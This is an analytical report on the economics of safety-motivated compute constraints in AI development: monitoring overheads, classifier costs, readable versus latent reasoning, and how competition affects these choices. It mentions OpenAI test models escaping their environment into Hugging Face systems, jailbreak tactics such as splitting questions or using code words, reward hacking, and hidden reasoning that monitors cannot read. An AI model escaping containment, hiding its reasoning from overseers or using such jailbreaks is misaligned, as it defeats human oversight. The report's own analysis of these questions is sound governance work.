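# Externalities and the competitive incentive to skip safety-motivated compute constraints in AI development

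## The argument and the terms it uses

Some measures that make artificial intelligence (AI) safer require developers to limit their use of computing power or divert some of it to safety work. A developer may cap how much a system can compute, run safety checks alongside it, set chips aside for safety research, or train its models more slowly than it could. Researchers in economics and AI governance have argued that competition tends to weaken such measures, because a developer that drops one keeps much of the gain while much of the added risk falls on other people. The first developer to drop a measure may also gain a lead, which may push its rivals to do the same.

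OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, adopted one such measure in August 2026. The month before, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI models being tested for offensive cyber skills had escaped their sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm. On 7 August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had a "critical" level of cyber ability under the company's own risk framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it now required automated monitoring whenever its stronger models trained or took tests with access to tools, and whenever Astra used tools at all. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, with wide variation between workloads. A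 company without monitoring could therefore do about a fifth more of the same work on the same chips.

The models would run without the monitors. OpenAI chose to pay for them and, as Constantin noted, not to charge customers for the overhead, while its rival Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. This one decision settles little about the argument, because OpenAI made it weeks after a serious incident and can reconsider it whenever chips run short.

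### Compute and its three uses

Compute usually means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, run and do research on AI models. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, a data project by the research group Epoch AI, measures compute in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Compute is expensive. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models.

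*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's compute among three uses: serving customers by running finished models for them, capability research that makes the next models stronger, and safety research that builds knowledge to lower the danger from later models. Extra compute for safety research has to come from one of the other two uses. In Gan's model, new capabilities arrive later if it comes from capability research, but on the same dates as before if it comes from serving customers.

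Outsiders rarely see how labs divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure leaves out the chips that serve customers.

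In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a hypothetical developer that uses 66% of its compute for capability research when nothing restrains it. Under an agreed slowdown, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. These figures are illustrative. Dean and Larsen's proposed workload log also lists monitoring separately, which is sensible because monitors like OpenAI's neither serve customers nor discover anything, so they fit badly into a three-way split.

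### What counts as a compute constraint

A compute constraint is a limit on compute, or a use of it, that the developer accepts in order to lower risk and could technically do without. The extra compute it takes, or the performance the developer gives up, is an artificial compute cost. It is "artificial" because it comes from a choice and not from hardware or prices. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) takes the term "safety tax" from the researcher Paul Christiano and uses it for the added cost of deploying a system that respects human values over an equivalent one that does not. This report uses "safety tax" for any loss of performance, money or time from making a system safer, including artificial compute costs.

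A chip shortage may slow a developer more than any safety measure would, but it fails both tests because nobody adopted it and the developer cannot choose to end it. An export control, by which a government stops a developer from buying certain chips, also fails. The government may have had security in mind, but the developer accepted nothing and has no idle capacity to switch back on. If a law required every developer to run monitors, the monitors would still be a compute constraint, because they would be there to lower risk and the models would work without them. The law would only make it more expensive to drop them.

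A developer that trains a smaller model to save money passes the first test, because it could have trained a larger one, but fails the second, because its reason was cost. The same small model would count if the developer had kept it small because it feared what a larger one might do. Motives are hard to see from outside, and a company has some reason to describe cost-cutting as caution. A rough check is whether the developer would keep the limit if compute were free, since one that only wanted to save money would then train the larger model.

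Delays are hard to classify. Suppose a developer finishes a model, holds it back for three months of outside testing, and meanwhile uses its chips to train the next one. It loses revenue, and so pays a safety tax, but it gives up no compute except what the tests use. Dean and Larsen likewise treat deployment lags and the reallocation of compute as different measures. OpenAI's decision, announced in August 2026, to keep its largest planned training run on hold is an intermediate case. It was a compute constraint, because the company chose not to use compute in a particular way for safety reasons. But OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and at least some of the chips were presumably free for that work, so the cost was probably lower than the size of the postponed run suggests.

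### Four kinds of constraint

The four kinds of compute constraints are limits on how much a system may compute, safety checks that use compute, less efficient methods that developers choose because people can inspect them, and slower or smaller training.

Limits on how much a system may compute have been debated the longest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea "stunting" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives slow hardware, reduced memory and restricted data as examples. Bostrom saw a dilemma in deciding how much to stunt a system, since too much produces just another piece of dumb software and too little leaves a system that can overcome its handicaps. Restricting the data is no more reliable, because a very capable system given only facts about peptide chemistry might still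 infer much else from them.

The media used "artificial stupidity" to describe the deliberate mistakes that programmers build into chatbots to make them seem human. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) extends the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. It proposes holding an AGI to human limits, some of them numerical. The AGI would perform no more operations per second than a human brain and would pause before processing an image. Its storage would stay below 10 gigabytes, because 10 gigabytes could hold an offline copy of Wikipedia.

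They acknowledged that a machine might use its operations more efficiently than a brain does, or buy more computing power online, and that a system under such heavy limits might not be generally intelligent at all. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, a shorter journal version, kept both the caps and the warning that limits on hardware are not enough. The 10-gigabyte storage cap is now out of date, since the leading language models take up far more. But developers still limit what their systems may compute. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, which amounts to a temporary cap of zero on one class of work.

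The worry about competition is nearly as old as the idea of stunting. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, includes the objection that such controls only hold a powerful system back until a less careful developer's unconstrained system overtakes it. The guide also acknowledges that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled system might be almost as useful as an unconstrained one. According to Danaher's summary for IEET, Bostrom thought developers might lose patience with tripwires, which are tests that shut a project down when a system crosses a certain line.

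Safety measures that use compute include OpenAI's monitors, the tests developers run before a release, and the reservation of chips for safety research. The compute they use is fairly easy to state because the chips can be counted.

When a developer picks a less efficient method because people can inspect it, the lost efficiency is harder to measure. A model that works through a problem in written sentences may need more computing than one that passes compact internal codes from step to step, but a supervisor can read the sentences. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggested something similar, an interface that would show supervisors which processes were running and how much computing power each had used. To learn how much efficiency it had given up, the developer would have to build the opaque version too and compare the two.

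Slower or smaller training is the compute constraint most discussed at the end of 2026. OpenAI's measures in August included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds for Anthropic to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for "common limits" that each developer could adopt. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore respect a limit on loss and still make its models stronger in that later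 stage.

### Three terms from economics

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. A brake failure can injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. Buyers have a reason to pay for brakes that protect themselves, but no one pays the carmaker on behalf of pedestrians or other drivers.

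To internalise a cost is to bear it oneself and so take it into account when making decisions. A tenant whose rent includes heating has little reason to shut the window in January until they have to pay the gas bill themselves. Customers, courts and regulators can likewise make a company bear the costs it imposes on others. Askell and colleagues argued that a firm with a long enough horizon should internalise the value of developing its products responsibly, but they doubted that these pressures were strong enough in AI, partly because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex system is.

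In a collective-action problem, each party makes the choice that is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had chosen together. At a seated concert, for example, one person stands to see better, the people behind have to stand to see at all, and soon everyone is standing with much the same view as before.

Externalities and collective-action problems often occur together, but either can occur alone. A developer with no rivals would still have little reason to count harm to strangers, and developers could face a collective-action problem over a danger that threatened only themselves. Askell and colleagues argue that responsible development is a collective-action problem if companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, as they believed many would. A company indifferent to the risk does not face this problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the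 Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the two pressures in a formal model. One is the hazard externality, the part of the shared catastrophe risk that a developer adds but does not count. The other is the contest for the prize, the commercial reward that goes to whichever developer leads the market.

### The five premises

The argument needs five premises, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

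1. *The constraint costs competitiveness.* Compute that goes to safety could have made the developer's products better, cheaper or earlier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* builds this into its model as an assumption: firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and more of one leaves less for the other. Jensen and colleagues allow for an exception. The safety tax may be small or absent where the market rewards only safe systems, and they doubt that many people would buy a self-driving car that was fast and unsafe. What real constraints cost is a matter for measurement.

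2. *The developer keeps much of the gain from dropping it.* OpenAI does not charge customers for its monitoring, so the chips it would free by switching the monitors off would be its own to use. In a fierce price war, part of such a saving would pass to customers.

3. *Much of the added risk falls on others.* When OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, they broke into another company's systems. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a market failure in which firms have less incentive to invest in safety if the resulting harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace. The developer still bears some of the risk, since it can lose customers and lawsuits, and a large enough disaster would not spare it.

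4. *The first to drop it gains a lead.* "First mover" here means the first developer to drop a constraint that its rivals still keep. Askell and colleagues use the phrase in its usual business sense, for the first company to develop a technology, and the two need not coincide: a developer that was far behind could drop its monitors and still arrive second. Arriving first can bring customers who find it troublesome to switch, and early access to scarce chips and staff. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from the market, however, and the authors accept that AI may offer no first-mover advantage.

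5. *Rivals then do better by following.* *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes actors who rush to deploy because they know that a competitor may reap the benefits of going first if they wait. Whether following really is a rival's best reply depends on the type of game the developers are in.

The argument depends heavily on the word "much" in premises 2 and 3. A developer has an incentive to keep a constraint if it bears enough of the added risk to outweigh the gain from dropping it, even if others bear the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dropping a constraint gains a developer 20 and adds an expected harm of 50. If the developer bears 10 of that harm, it comes out 10 ahead by dropping the constraint, while society as a whole is 30 worse off. If it would bear 25, it does better to keep the constraint, even though the other half of the harm would fall on others.

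A lead worth another 10 would again give the developer reason to drop the constraint. If rivals then drop theirs too, the lead disappears but the added risk remains. If they do not, only one developer is careless, which may be dangerous but is not a race to the bottom. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly qualifies its account of the collective-action problem, noting that competition does not always reduce safety and that liability, coordination or the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome.

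## What a compute constraint costs the developer who keeps it

The first premise is that a constraint makes the developer who keeps it less competitive. The loss varies widely. One kind of filter now adds about 1% to the compute needed to run a model, while OpenAI's monitors add around 20% to the compute used for the work they monitor. For other constraints, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable, there are few good measurements.

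### The safety tax and its kinds

Paul Christiano used the phrase "alignment tax" in a talk in August 2019 and, according to Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher. An aligned system tries to do what people want of it. Christiano worried that someone might have to choose between a robustly aligned system and a more competent one.

*Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI risk, uses "safety tax" as a synonym and describes two extremes. If there were no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If the tax were as high as possible, alignment would destroy all of the system's performance, and the only choices would be an unaligned system or none. For a tax between these extremes, Christiano saw two options: companies and governments can accept it, or researchers can reduce it.

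Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payments to people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the aligned model is ready.

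Leike proposed measuring a performance tax by the extra compute needed to recover the lost performance. Suppose an aligned model matches the unaligned one only if it answers every question twice and keeps the better answer. It uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, Leike puts the tax at 40%. The figure should be 30%, because the unaligned model also makes one attempt at each of those tasks and only the other three are extra.

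Artificial compute costs can fall under any of the three kinds of safety tax. A monitor that checks every answer makes each one more expensive, which affects customers much as a slightly worse model at the old price would. Chips reserved for safety research are a development tax, and slower training delays deployment. Safety staff's salaries are part of the safety tax but not of the compute cost.

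Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who build on a company's models can easily switch to another supplier. One example was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The competitors were more widely used, though Leike acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways. Even a company with no rivals would lose revenue if its model were weaker or released later.

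### Filters and monitors

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a safety check, in this case its Constitutional Classifiers. These smaller models read what users ask and what the main model answers, and block dangerous material. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get a model to answer nearly every forbidden question in a field.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, that guarded a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against requests about chemical weapons. The guarded system blocked 95% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Sonnet alone. The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues based this estimate on the cost per token (a word or part of a word) for a random sample of queries to Anthropic's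 chat service, and assumed that the classifiers ran efficiently. The guarded system also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, a loss to customers that is not included in a measure of compute.

Sharma and colleagues considered this acceptable for practical use. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the overhead and the refusals had limited the system's viability. Several people worked on both papers. Their change of view is some evidence for the first premise, since the same company that had been willing to accept these drawbacks also thought removing them was worth a good deal of engineering.

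Attackers had learned to split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model answer in code words. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its question. This halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but used 50% more compute. They then screened the traffic with a classifier that uses less compute, and passed only about a tenth of it to the more demanding one. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut compute use by a factor of 5.4.

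In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while writing its answer. For a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on for a closer look. Cunningham and colleagues compared the four designs:

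| Design | Compute relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% in the last row is a share of the older classifiers' compute, not the main model's. Taking 3.5% of the original 23.7% gives about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% overhead that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The match can only be approximate because the older pair in this comparison was not quite the system that Sharma and colleagues measured.

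These overheads apply only to the compute that serves customers. Gan cites one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of compute spending went on other things. An overhead of 23.7% on the remaining 27% would equal about 6% of the lab's total compute spending, and an overhead of 1% would equal less than 0.3%.

The overhead of other checks may not fall in the same way. OpenAI's monitors still added about 20% in August 2026, months after Anthropic had reduced the overhead of its classifiers to about 1%. Anthropic's classifiers look for a narrow class of content in conversations, while OpenAI's monitors may have to assess whether a long series of actions amounts to misbehaviour, which is probably harder than recognising a recipe for a nerve agent.

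### Reasoning that people can read

A model writes out its reasoning, or "chain of thought", one token at a time, which makes long reasoning slow and expensive. But written reasoning can greatly benefit safety. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI found that monitors given the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting tested than monitors that saw only a model's actions and answers.

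OpenAI introduced the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra compute and the lost capability that a developer accepts to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Its researchers trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times the initial training compute of the smallest, and tested them on science, mathematics and programming. A small model that reasoned at length could do about as well as a large model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor, but it needed more compute to run. If a developer spent that extra compute on longer reasoning in the large model instead, it would get slightly better answers but reasoning that was harder to monitor. OpenAI's announcement plots this trade-off but gives no general percentage. The researchers trained each model only once, and they did not count the longer wait for an answer.

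Keeping a model's reasoning readable could mean giving up much more efficiency if models no longer had to write their reasoning down. In latent reasoning, a model passes lists of numbers from one step to the next and puts only the answer into words. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) tested this on a safety classifier. With six hidden steps, the classifier took 342 milliseconds per query, while a comparable classifier that reasoned in text took 4,408 milliseconds, about 13 times as long. The hidden steps closed most or all of the accuracy gap between the two classifiers. A developer could therefore make one safety measure faster by giving up another, since the monitor's own reasoning would no longer be readable.

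*RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system that replaced about 2,840 tokens of written reasoning with 10 hidden ones and produced recommendations of comparable quality. The saving in its efficiency test was 71.1%, much smaller than the fall in tokens, because the system still has to process its inputs and write its output. In *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters took 71 seconds per mathematics problem when it reasoned in text, producing about 41 tokens per second, compared with the equivalent of 73 tokens per second with hidden reasoning.

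This evidence does not establish how much a leading developer gives up by keeping reasoning readable. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes models of up to 8 billion parameters as "large-scale", but the leading models are far larger. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) found that a standard version of latent reasoning performed far worse than written reasoning and worked only after the researchers got several training choices right. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), removing the hidden steps sometimes made almost no difference to a model's performance, which suggests that the steps were not always doing the reasoning.

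Hidden reasoning may also be partly readable. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* presents evidence that the hidden numbers represent meaningful steps and that researchers can change the model's answer by altering them. The flow-matching system includes a decoder that turns its hidden steps back into text. If such translations proved reliable, a developer could keep most of the saving and still monitor the model. But the monitor would then depend on a faithful translation as well as on the reasoning itself.

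To limit hidden reasoning, a developer would need a way to measure how much of it a model can do. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes one. Serial depth is roughly the number of calculations that a system must do one after another, and opaque serial depth is how many of them it can do without writing anything that people can read. The paper gives an algorithm that calculates an upper bound on opaque serial depth for a given design. A developer could then aim for a model that reasons at length but can do little of that reasoning without writing it in a form people can read.

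Keeping reasoning readable may restrict training as well. OpenAI aims not to put strong optimisation pressure directly on its models' chains of thought, because reasoning trained to look good may no longer show what the model is doing. That policy probably rules out some ways of making the reasoning shorter and cheaper to generate.

### Compute for safety research

A developer that reserves compute for safety research gives up that share for other work. Anthropic estimated that safety research used 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, a rare public measurement. The 5% in Gan's model is an assumption, and OpenAI's 20% was a pledge, made in 2023, about future use.

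A developer that takes the compute from customers loses some revenue. Gan points out that if it takes the compute from capability research instead, customers wait longer both for better models and for the chips that the research would free up when it finished.

### From compute to months

A developer competing for a lead will want to know how much time a constraint costs. Suppose that compute doubles every six months and that capability depends on nothing else. A developer that gives up a fraction *f* of its compute then reaches each level of capability late by

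6 × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*)) months.

Giving up half of its compute sets the developer back one doubling, or six months. Giving up a quarter delays it by about 2.5 months, and giving up 5% by about two weeks. The delay does not build up, so a developer that gives up a quarter of its compute every year stays 2.5 months behind where it would have been.

An overhead must first be converted to a share of total compute. Monitoring that uses 20% as much compute as the work it watches takes one sixth of the total, and it delays the developer by about 1.6 months if it covers everything the developer does. An overhead of 23.7% gives a delay of 1.8 months, and one of 1% gives less than three days. If the 13-fold difference in the guardrail test applied to all of a developer's compute, keeping the reasoning readable would delay the developer by 22 months. That is very unlikely, since the test measured waiting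 time on a single task, but it shows why the argument depends so much on the progress of hidden reasoning.

Diminishing returns to compute narrow the performance gap but do not shorten these delays. Jensen and colleagues assume that performance rises as a power of compute. With an exponent of one half, which they use in one example, a developer with 25% less compute has a system that performs about 13% worse. Catching up still takes 2.5 months, because additional compute also improves performance less.

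The result changes if capability builds up gradually from research, as it does in Gan's model. Compute sets the pace of research in that model, and halving the share of compute for capability research slows it to about 71% of its original pace. A developer at full speed reaches the end point of the model after 18 months. The table, calculated from Gan's equations, gives the delay in reaching that point for a developer that reduces its research share from the start.

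| Share of compute given up | Delay if compute alone sets capability | Delay after 18 months in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 months | 0.3 months |
| 25% | 2.5 months | 1.7 months |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 4.1 months |

The delays in Gan's model are shorter because the developer starts where it would have been without the constraint and falls behind gradually. Over a longer period, the delays would approach the figures in the middle column.

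Better algorithms could shorten the delays further. If improved methods doubled the effective compute of each chip every six months, on top of the growth in chips, the developer's total effective compute would double every three months and the delays in the middle column would halve. But researchers need compute to find and test better methods, so a developer that cuts its research compute may also slow its algorithmic progress, unless it can copy its rivals' algorithms. If compute doubled every twelve months instead of the assumed six, the delays would be twice as long, and a chip shortage would have a similar effect.

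The conversion also leaves out data, staff and luck, and it applies only when the compute comes from capability research. A filter on customers' conversations makes the current model more expensive but doesn't have to delay the next one, so Leike's 10% is the relevant comparison there.

### Safety work that pays for itself

Some safety work leaves a developer better off. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training its language model GPT-3 with human feedback to follow instructions. Leike guessed that InstructGPT had cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. In human evaluations, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For most customers, then, the performance tax was strongly negative. Leike added that the comparison did not cover restrictions on content, which might carry a tax of their own.

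Competitors have no reason to skip training like this, because a company that wanted only to please its customers would do it anyway. For the same reason, it hardly counts as a compute constraint. The objection is stronger against measures that a developer adopts for safety and then finds useful.

Readable reasoning is the best candidate for a safety constraint that doesn't reduce performance. Models write out their reasoning mainly because it helps them reach the right answer, and safety monitors benefit without the developer giving anything up. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor even when that isn't a goal of the training. OpenAI found a similar improvement early in two of its large training runs and little change afterwards. According to the same 2026 paper, however,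 training with longer contexts may reduce this benefit while raising performance, and a developer would then have to choose between the two.

A developer sometimes recovers part of the cost of monitors. Some monitoring is for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating, for example by passing a programming test without solving the problem. Customers who pay for working code don't want that either. A filter against chemical weapons, in contrast, offers most customers nothing. Safety research can also help with products, and Gan notes that even legitimate safety research may advance capability. When it does, the research costs the developer less overall, but it also improves safety less because stronger models arrive sooner.

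A cap on computation or a slower training run seems less likely to improve a product. Such measures are meant to keep the system weaker or delay it, so any commercial benefit would have to come from avoiding accidents.

Leike also suggested that even a very high tax might be acceptable for AI systems that a company uses internally for alignment research, because those systems do not have to compete for customers. If the research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise this to only 11%. Leike thought that a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable in some cases, although delay would still be a problem if alignment could not keep up with capabilities. The calculation also assumes that the next model's own tax is not much higher, because taxes would otherwise compound from one generation to the next.

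### What happens when the cost falls

In the earlier invented example, dropping a constraint gained the developer 20, while its share of the expected harm was only 10. If engineers made the constraint less burdensome, so that dropping it gained only 5, the developer would do better to keep it. This would be true without a law or agreement, even though the developer would still bear only a fifth of the harm.

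Lower overhead also weakens the later premises. A developer that switches off a filter with a 1% overhead gains at most a few days, which is too little to build much of a lead, so its rivals would have little reason to follow. This is the strength of Christiano's second approach, since a company that cares little about safety may still keep a measure with almost no overhead.

Current safety measures may become cheaper, but the total cost of safety can still rise if stronger models require new ones. Leike expected that developers would at some point be unable to align more capable models with the same techniques. Better engineering can reduce the cost of slower training and reserved chips only indirectly, because the developer gives up that compute on purpose. It can help researchers learn more about safety from each chip or month of delay, so that they need fewer chips or less delay.

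## What a developer gains by being ahead

A developer that drops a compute constraint gets back some chips or time. AI developers probably keep only a small part of the value their models create, and the leads of 2026 lasted for months at most. This weakens the second premise, that the developer keeps much of what the chips or time are worth, and the fourth, that it also gains a lead over its rivals. But a small part of a very large sum is still a strong incentive, and some of what a leader earns would otherwise have gone to its rivals.

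### Value created and value kept

If a better model saves a law firm ten hours of work and the firm pays $5 for it, nearly all of the value goes to the firm and its clients. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used data on US business between 1948 and 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations to society, while most of the rest went to consumers. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% at first and that their profits then shrank by around 20% a year.

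AI customers have benefited because costs have fallen unusually fast. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

The second premise therefore has to mean that a developer's gain exceeds its own share of the added risk, not that the developer keeps most of the benefits. In the earlier invented example, the developer gains 20 and bears 10 of the expected harm of 50, so it comes out ahead whether its 20 is the whole benefit or 2% of it.

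If the developer's gain of 20 is only 2% of the total benefit, dropping the constraint brings society a benefit of 1,000, far more than the expected harm of 50. Someone who wants faster AI could therefore accept all five premises and still conclude that competition pushes developers in the right direction, because the uncompensated benefits to other people exceed the uncompensated harms.

That reply is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus's 2% figure covers innovations over their whole lives, whereas a developer that drops a constraint usually releases much the same model a few weeks sooner, so its customers gain only the value of having it for those weeks. The reply also depends on the developer's 20 being a share of a larger new benefit, which is not true of any part taken from rivals.

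### What reaches the developer

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, compared with a profit of $974 million in the second, after spending $5 billion on compute rented at short notice (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Much of what customers pay an AI developer goes to the owners of chips and data centres.

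A company that rents chips gains from freeing up compute even if it never gets ahead of anyone, because it can replace rented chips with those used for safety work and keep the saving. Cutting Anthropic's bill for short-term compute by a tenth would have removed most of its loss for the quarter.

Developers get far more money from investors than from profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the company's filing to go public that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. Investors pay for the position they expect a company to hold, so a lead can bring in money before it brings in customers. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, prediction markets marked the company down by about 4%, and Mowshowitz thought the fall would have been larger if people hadn't already known about the trouble. Parekh (2026),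 in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put the company's value at about $1.2 trillion in late November. At that valuation, a 4% fall is about $48 billion, almost three times the company's third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, gathered major investors in San Francisco to calm their concerns about the slowdown, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. The Axios article *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes pressure on both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep offering better models so that they can justify their valuations. Anthropic's managers have some legal room to resist this pressure. The company's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that it is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' returns against the responsible development of AI. The law lets the company decide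 how much revenue to give up for that balance.

A high valuation also helps a developer hire, since AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares. Researchers may prefer to work on the best model, though nobody seems to have measured how many people a lead of a few months attracts.

### Customers taken from rivals

Economists call it business stealing when part of a company's gain is its rivals' loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a slightly better model brings its developer $10 million in sales, but $8 million of that comes from customers who switch from a rival whose model is almost as good. Total industry sales rise by only $2 million. The developer still counts the full $10 million when it values the improvement, so it will give up more safety for it than it would if it owned both companies. The customers who switch also benefit, but only by the small difference between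 the two models.

Small differences between models matter most where customers compete with one another. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the examples of automated trading, where a tiny speed advantage can decide who profits, and law, where each side wants to defeat the other's argument. A trading firm may therefore pay a great deal for the best model and very little for the second best.

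Revenue figures for 2026 show how fast business can move. A run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| 2026 | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $10 billion | $21 billion | 32% |
| August | $65 billion | $40 billion | 62% |
| November | $81 billion | about $70 billion | 54% |

The January figures are estimates by TickerTrends, a firm that tracks private companies, reported in 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic ARR达741亿美元，大幅领先OpenAI，但增速开始放缓*. The August figures come from Begeek's *La folle ascension d'Anthropic face à OpenAI* (2026), and the November figures come from Parekh, whose figure for Anthropic dates from the end of October. TickerTrends' July figure for Anthropic was $74 billion, well above Begeek's August figure, so its estimates may be too high.

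By April, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business customers, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Its second-quarter sales were also higher, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). In the third quarter its revenue grew by 45%, which was slow for Anthropic. Mowshowitz connects this slow growth with a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practical use, people disliked several of them, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Summer may also have been a slow season, and Anthropic's data retention terms had put some customers off one of its models.

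If Anthropic had kept its August share of the two companies' combined run rate, its own run rate would have reached about $93 billion by November instead of $81 billion. The difference, roughly $12 billion a year, went to OpenAI. Not all of that is business stealing, since Astra may have persuaded some customers to buy AI services they would not have bought from anyone.

Anthropic's own revenue rose throughout. The two companies' combined run rate grew nearly fivefold between January and November, so most of their new revenue came from new spending, and business stealing determined how they split it. If the market grows more slowly, more of any developer's gains will have to come from its rivals.

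OpenAI won back a good part of the market despite a 20% overhead from monitoring Astra, though it might have gained more without the monitoring.

### What could make a lead last

Much of the value of a short lead, such as the 1.6 months gained by dropping a 20% overhead, depends on what the developer keeps after its rivals catch up.

A developer that loses its lead may still keep its customers. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to twelve months, while the costs of switching supplier last longer. Its main evidence is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which companies have built into the systems they use to test and release software. They would have to redo some of that integration to replace the underlying model.

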